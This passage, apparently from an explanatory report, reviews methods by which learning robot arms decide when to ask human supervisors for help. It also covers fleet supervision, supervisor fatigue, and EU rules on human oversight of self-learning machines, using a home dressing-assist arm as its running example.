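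If the copies disagree, they lack training data, but they can also agree on a wrong action. Suppose the thumb was straight in every demonstration. When the thumb bends, three copies might propose pulling the sleeve 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 centimetres. These distances are so close that the robot doesn't ask for help, although it shouldn't pull at all.

*Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks* (Oh and Matsubara, 2024) tested this weakness in tight spaces. In one simulation, a small disc had to pass through two gaps without touching the walls, and a program acted as the expert.

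| Method | Successful attempts during training | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger, with help at random times | 52% | 79% |
| EnsembleDAgger, which uses disagreement only | 73% | 96% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 78% | 95% |
| Oh and Matsubara's method | 96% | 100% |

EnsembleDAgger often didn't trigger a request for help in the gaps, where even a small error caused a collision. ThriftyDAgger did little better because it has to learn its risk estimate from collisions. Oh and Matsubara estimate that it needs hundreds of them, which would be unacceptable if the obstacle were someone's face.

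Their own method infers danger from how people move. People slow down in tight places, so the software learns the demonstrator's usual speed in each situation and calculates

$$\text{risk}(s) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2(s)}{\mu_{\text{speed}}(s) + \sigma_{\text{speed}}(s)}$$

The risk score is the disagreement among the policy's copies divided by the sum of the average speed and its typical variation, so slow, consistent movement raises the score. When four experienced people taught a real arm two assembly tasks, all training attempts succeeded with this method, compared with about 40% with EnsembleDAgger. The researchers had set both methods to call for human control in half of the training situations, so the perfect success rate partly reflects how much people controlled the arm.

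The formula is still a poor defence against a confident mistake. If the copies agree completely, the numerator is zero, so the formula gives a risk of zero however narrow the gap. A demonstrator who rushes the cuff past a thumb also teaches the robot that the movement needs little care.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate task progress from camera images, instead of relying on the policy's own confidence. The robot requests help if estimated progress falls sharply over a short period, as when it drops a cup, or levels off over a longer one.

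The researchers tested the rule on 150 recorded attempts at each of four simulated tasks. They averaged the percentage of failures it caught and the percentage of successes it left uninterrupted. At the rule's best settings, that average was at least 96% on every task. But the model measures progress, not comfort. If the cuff moves steadily up the arm while crushing a thumb, measured progress keeps rising and the robot doesn't ask for help. People in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study also tended to step in when progress stalled, so a supervisor and the software could miss the same hazard.

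In *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm pauses whenever its camera shows something risky or unfamiliar. A detector predicts a risk $\mu$ with uncertainty $\sigma$, and the arm stops if $\mu + \sigma$ exceeds 0.5. A person then labels the situation safe or risky. Across three tasks, the detector caught 74% to 92% of faults of a kind absent from its training, such as a hand or tangled cables in view, compared with 28% to 52% for a standard neural network.

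This is the most relevant of these results for someone sitting beside a robot, though the test conditions were easier than those in a home. The arm repeated fixed paths in a laboratory, so an unfamiliar image usually meant that something had changed. A robot that is still learning moves differently from one version of its policy to the next, so it might pause far more often. The software also labels every frame safe if nobody flags a fault during an attempt, so a missed hazard can train the detector to classify similar hazards as safe.

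Other recent methods try to improve the timing of a robot's requests for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* trains the robot to ask for help when a person would have stepped in, because a fixed uncertainty threshold matches people's choices poorly and doesn't adapt as the policy improves. The robot could therefore also learn to miss the problems that people miss. *INSIGHT* (2025) estimates uncertainty from the internal outputs of large robot models, and worked most reliably when people had labelled its training data in detail.

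*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the human is likely to help. The navigating robot in the study learns from how useful past interventions were and how well it performed alone. It raised fewer unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse. This is promising for supervisors overloaded with requests, but a hazard that the supervisor can't fix still needs a response, so such a robot should stop by itself when it decides not to ask.

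### Sharing supervisors across a fleet

When many robots ask at once, something has to decide who gets help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues, in *Fleet-DAgger*, give each robot a priority score and send the next free person to the robot with the highest. They judge the results by return on human effort:

$$\text{return} = \frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human time}}$$

for $M$ people and $N$ robots. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, their best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With four real arms pushing blocks and two remote people, the improvement was small. One problem was that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a robot that had learned from them could be uncertain without needing help.

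The rule normally sends help first to robots that have already failed, then to uncertain robots, then to robots at risk of failing. This order makes sense for throughput, because a robot that has dropped its block does no work until someone resets it. In homes it could be dangerous, because an arm that had dropped a spoon would get help before one about to pull on a trapped thumb. A fleet that touches people should give priority to preventing imminent injury, and each arm should stop safely while it waits.

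The simulated supervisors were programs, and Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors are perfectly aware of every robot and can switch between them instantly. An overloaded person loses these abilities first, so the experiments don't show how many home robot arms ten people could safely supervise. Fan-out estimates for remotely driven robots, at around two per person, are a more cautious guide.

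### Letting a program intervene

*UniIntervene++* (October 2026) hands most of the supervisor's routine work to software. A scheduler chooses which of three controllers drives the arm: the learning policy, a routine that steers it back towards a successful demonstration, or a structured program of moves and grips for the task. It compares the reward it expects from each, subtracting a small penalty for using either of the last two. It also periodically runs the policy without help to test it, and lengthens these trials as the policy passes them.

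On five real tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, the trained policy succeeded 89.67% of the time, 6 percentage points more than the best alternative. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps, while the two automated helpers controlled it for about 55%. Much of the improvement came from the structured program, since success fell to zero without it on both tasks the researchers retested.

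Those few human takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the policy entered unsafe states. The software handled most of the routine mistakes and left the dangerous ones to a person. In a run of 50,000 steps, which takes about 80 minutes, 0.77% is less than a minute of driving. The supervisor therefore waits for rare signals and gets little practice at the controls, and under those conditions people miss hazards and take over clumsily. The method saves labour, but near a person it would need force limits and a safety filter underneath. The unassisted trials would also be safer on a dummy than on the user.

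### Making supervisors' mistakes less likely

Companies can also change the supervisor's job. The evidence for doing so comes mostly from laboratory vigilance tasks, cars and software, so it is more useful for deciding which way to change the job than for setting exact numbers.

Supervisors could reasonably rotate every half hour, because detection typically starts to decline within 20 to 35 minutes and Mackworth's half-hour breaks restored it. However, each newcomer needs time to catch up, which took Bainbridge's plant operators 15 to 30 minutes. Supervisors who arrive 15 minutes early for a half-hour watch spend a third of their time preparing. Changing supervisors between tasks would reduce the risk that a newcomer takes over while an arm is halfway through a sleeve.

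**Attention monitoring.** Uber's camera would have shown the operator looking down, but nobody reviewed the recordings in time to help. A monitor that immediately stops or slows the robot would be more useful. Oh and Matsubara used a simple version in their physical tests, where the learned policy moved the arm only while someone held down a button, so dropping the controller stopped the robot. However, a supervisor can hold a button while watching television, and even an eye tracker can't detect whether someone looking at a snag has noticed it.

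Assigning each supervisor three arms instead of six roughly halves the chance that a second arm will need help while the supervisor is busy with the first, but it doubles the number of supervisors needed. An arm with no alarm still needs its own supervisor.

A second supervisor helps most if their errors differ from the first supervisor's. Two people watching the same camera will both miss a thumb that the camera can't see. Cymek and colleagues' inspection experiment suggests that people may also try less hard when they share a task. A care worker in the room would help more than a second person in the office, because the care worker can see behind the sleeve and hear the user complain.

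A gradual handover like the one in *ROVE* reduces sudden jumps and gives the operator a moment to understand the scene. It is a good choice when the arm is holding an empty cup in mid-air, but a bad one when the cuff is already tight.

**Review before training.** Saunders and colleagues found that correcting the Blocker's labels cut deaths in Road Runner twentyfold, which is unusually direct evidence for this measure. Review also requires few resources. A reviewer can keep a bad correction out of the next policy but can't undo the injury it caused. The reviewer should also ask the user whether anything hurt, since a recording of a successful dressing may not show pain.

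### What standards and laws assume about supervisors

For safety, industrial standards rely mainly on the machine and how it is installed. According to *Safer, clearer and more explicit*, a summary by the manufacturer Universal Robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires more than twenty safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition. The 2025 edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

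The home arm falls outside ISO 10218, which excludes healthcare robots, service robots, consumer products and aids for physically impaired people. ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those that physically assist people.

When ISO/TS 15066 was still a draft, Eder and colleagues objected that this approach suits robots that keep learning poorly, because they have no finished task for experts to assess. They added that approving the human's demonstration isn't enough, because the robot may learn a different movement. In one experiment they cite, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum with a hand motion quite unlike the demonstrator's. Experts could assess a home arm's fixed force limit once, even though they could not reassess the arm itself after every five attempts.

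The European Union's AI Act gives the supervisor a larger role. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, override the system and stop it in a safe state. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

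Awareness is a weak remedy for fading attention, since urging people to concentrate had no effect in Mackworth's experiments. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of hazards that an overseer must catch, so a company could provide a stop button and training without showing that its supervisors press the button in time.

Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply directly to most robots. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, moving machinery to a separate list of product laws. According to its recitals, products covered by these laws are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the Act. The amendment also changed the start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives as 2 August 2028.

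Equivalent duties should apply to robots through the Machinery Regulation instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that the European Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation. The new provisions must apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Their practical effect will depend on their exact wording, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes. If the home arm counts as a medical device, the duties may instead come from the AI Act itself, which still applies directly to products covered by medical-device law.

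The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), is due to apply from January 2027. It covers learning machines under the term "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. An independent body must assess any learning component that performs a safety function. This requirement gives manufacturers a good reason to keep the force limit and the emergency stop fixed while letting the policy learn.

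The regulation also describes a remote supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery, whose job is narrower than that of the technicians who steer home robots. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its movement and surroundings while doing so. The machine has to alert the supervisor to present or impending danger. These rules wisely avoid relying on a person to spot every hazard unaided, but the machine can't alert anyone to a trapped thumb that its sensors don't detect.

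For systems that continue to learn, other articles of the AI Act require providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. They also exempt changes from a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one. Neither provision clearly covers a supervisor's harmful correction that becomes training data, because the error starts with a person rather than with the system's output.

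Robots may also learn in real homes before they reach the market. The amendment lets EU countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery if they first adopt detailed rules that protect health and safety. Those rules would be a good place to require companies to record supervisors' missed and harmful interventions.

### What the limits cost

One objection to these limits is that they would make a robot too slow to learn and too weak to help. They can substantially reduce the amount of practice it gets. In an invented example, each dressing attempt takes 60 seconds, and the arm moves for 20 of them. At a quarter of the speed, the attempt takes 120 seconds, and the arm gets 30 attempts an hour instead of 60. If the arm slows down only for the five seconds when it is close to the user, it gets 48.

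The measured drawbacks of having a robot ask for help are often small. In Oh and Matsubara's simulation, three methods let the robot judge when to ask. The one with the safest training also had the highest final success rate, though its lead over the other two was not statistically significant. On a real robot arm, that method needed slightly fewer takeovers than EnsembleDAgger. Vanc and colleagues' detector correctly judged 99% of the door-opening test cases, catching every fault with one false alarm.

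Some kinds of caution do slow learning. In the same simulation, Oh and Matsubara tested HG-DAgger with a programmed expert that timed its takeovers to prevent failures. The trained policy succeeded only 60% of the time on its own, because the expert kept stepping in around the same places and the robot got too little practice elsewhere. In part of EnsembleDAgger's threshold range, settings that made training safer also made the final policy worse.

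These experiments measured the burden of help requests and takeovers, not the drawbacks of a force limit. A limit low enough to protect a thumb may leave the home arm too weak to pull a tight cuff over a stiff elbow, so the user has to wait for a carer to finish the job. Raising the limit would solve this but increase the risk of injuring the thumb. A looser cardigan would also solve it, and would make the snag less likely.
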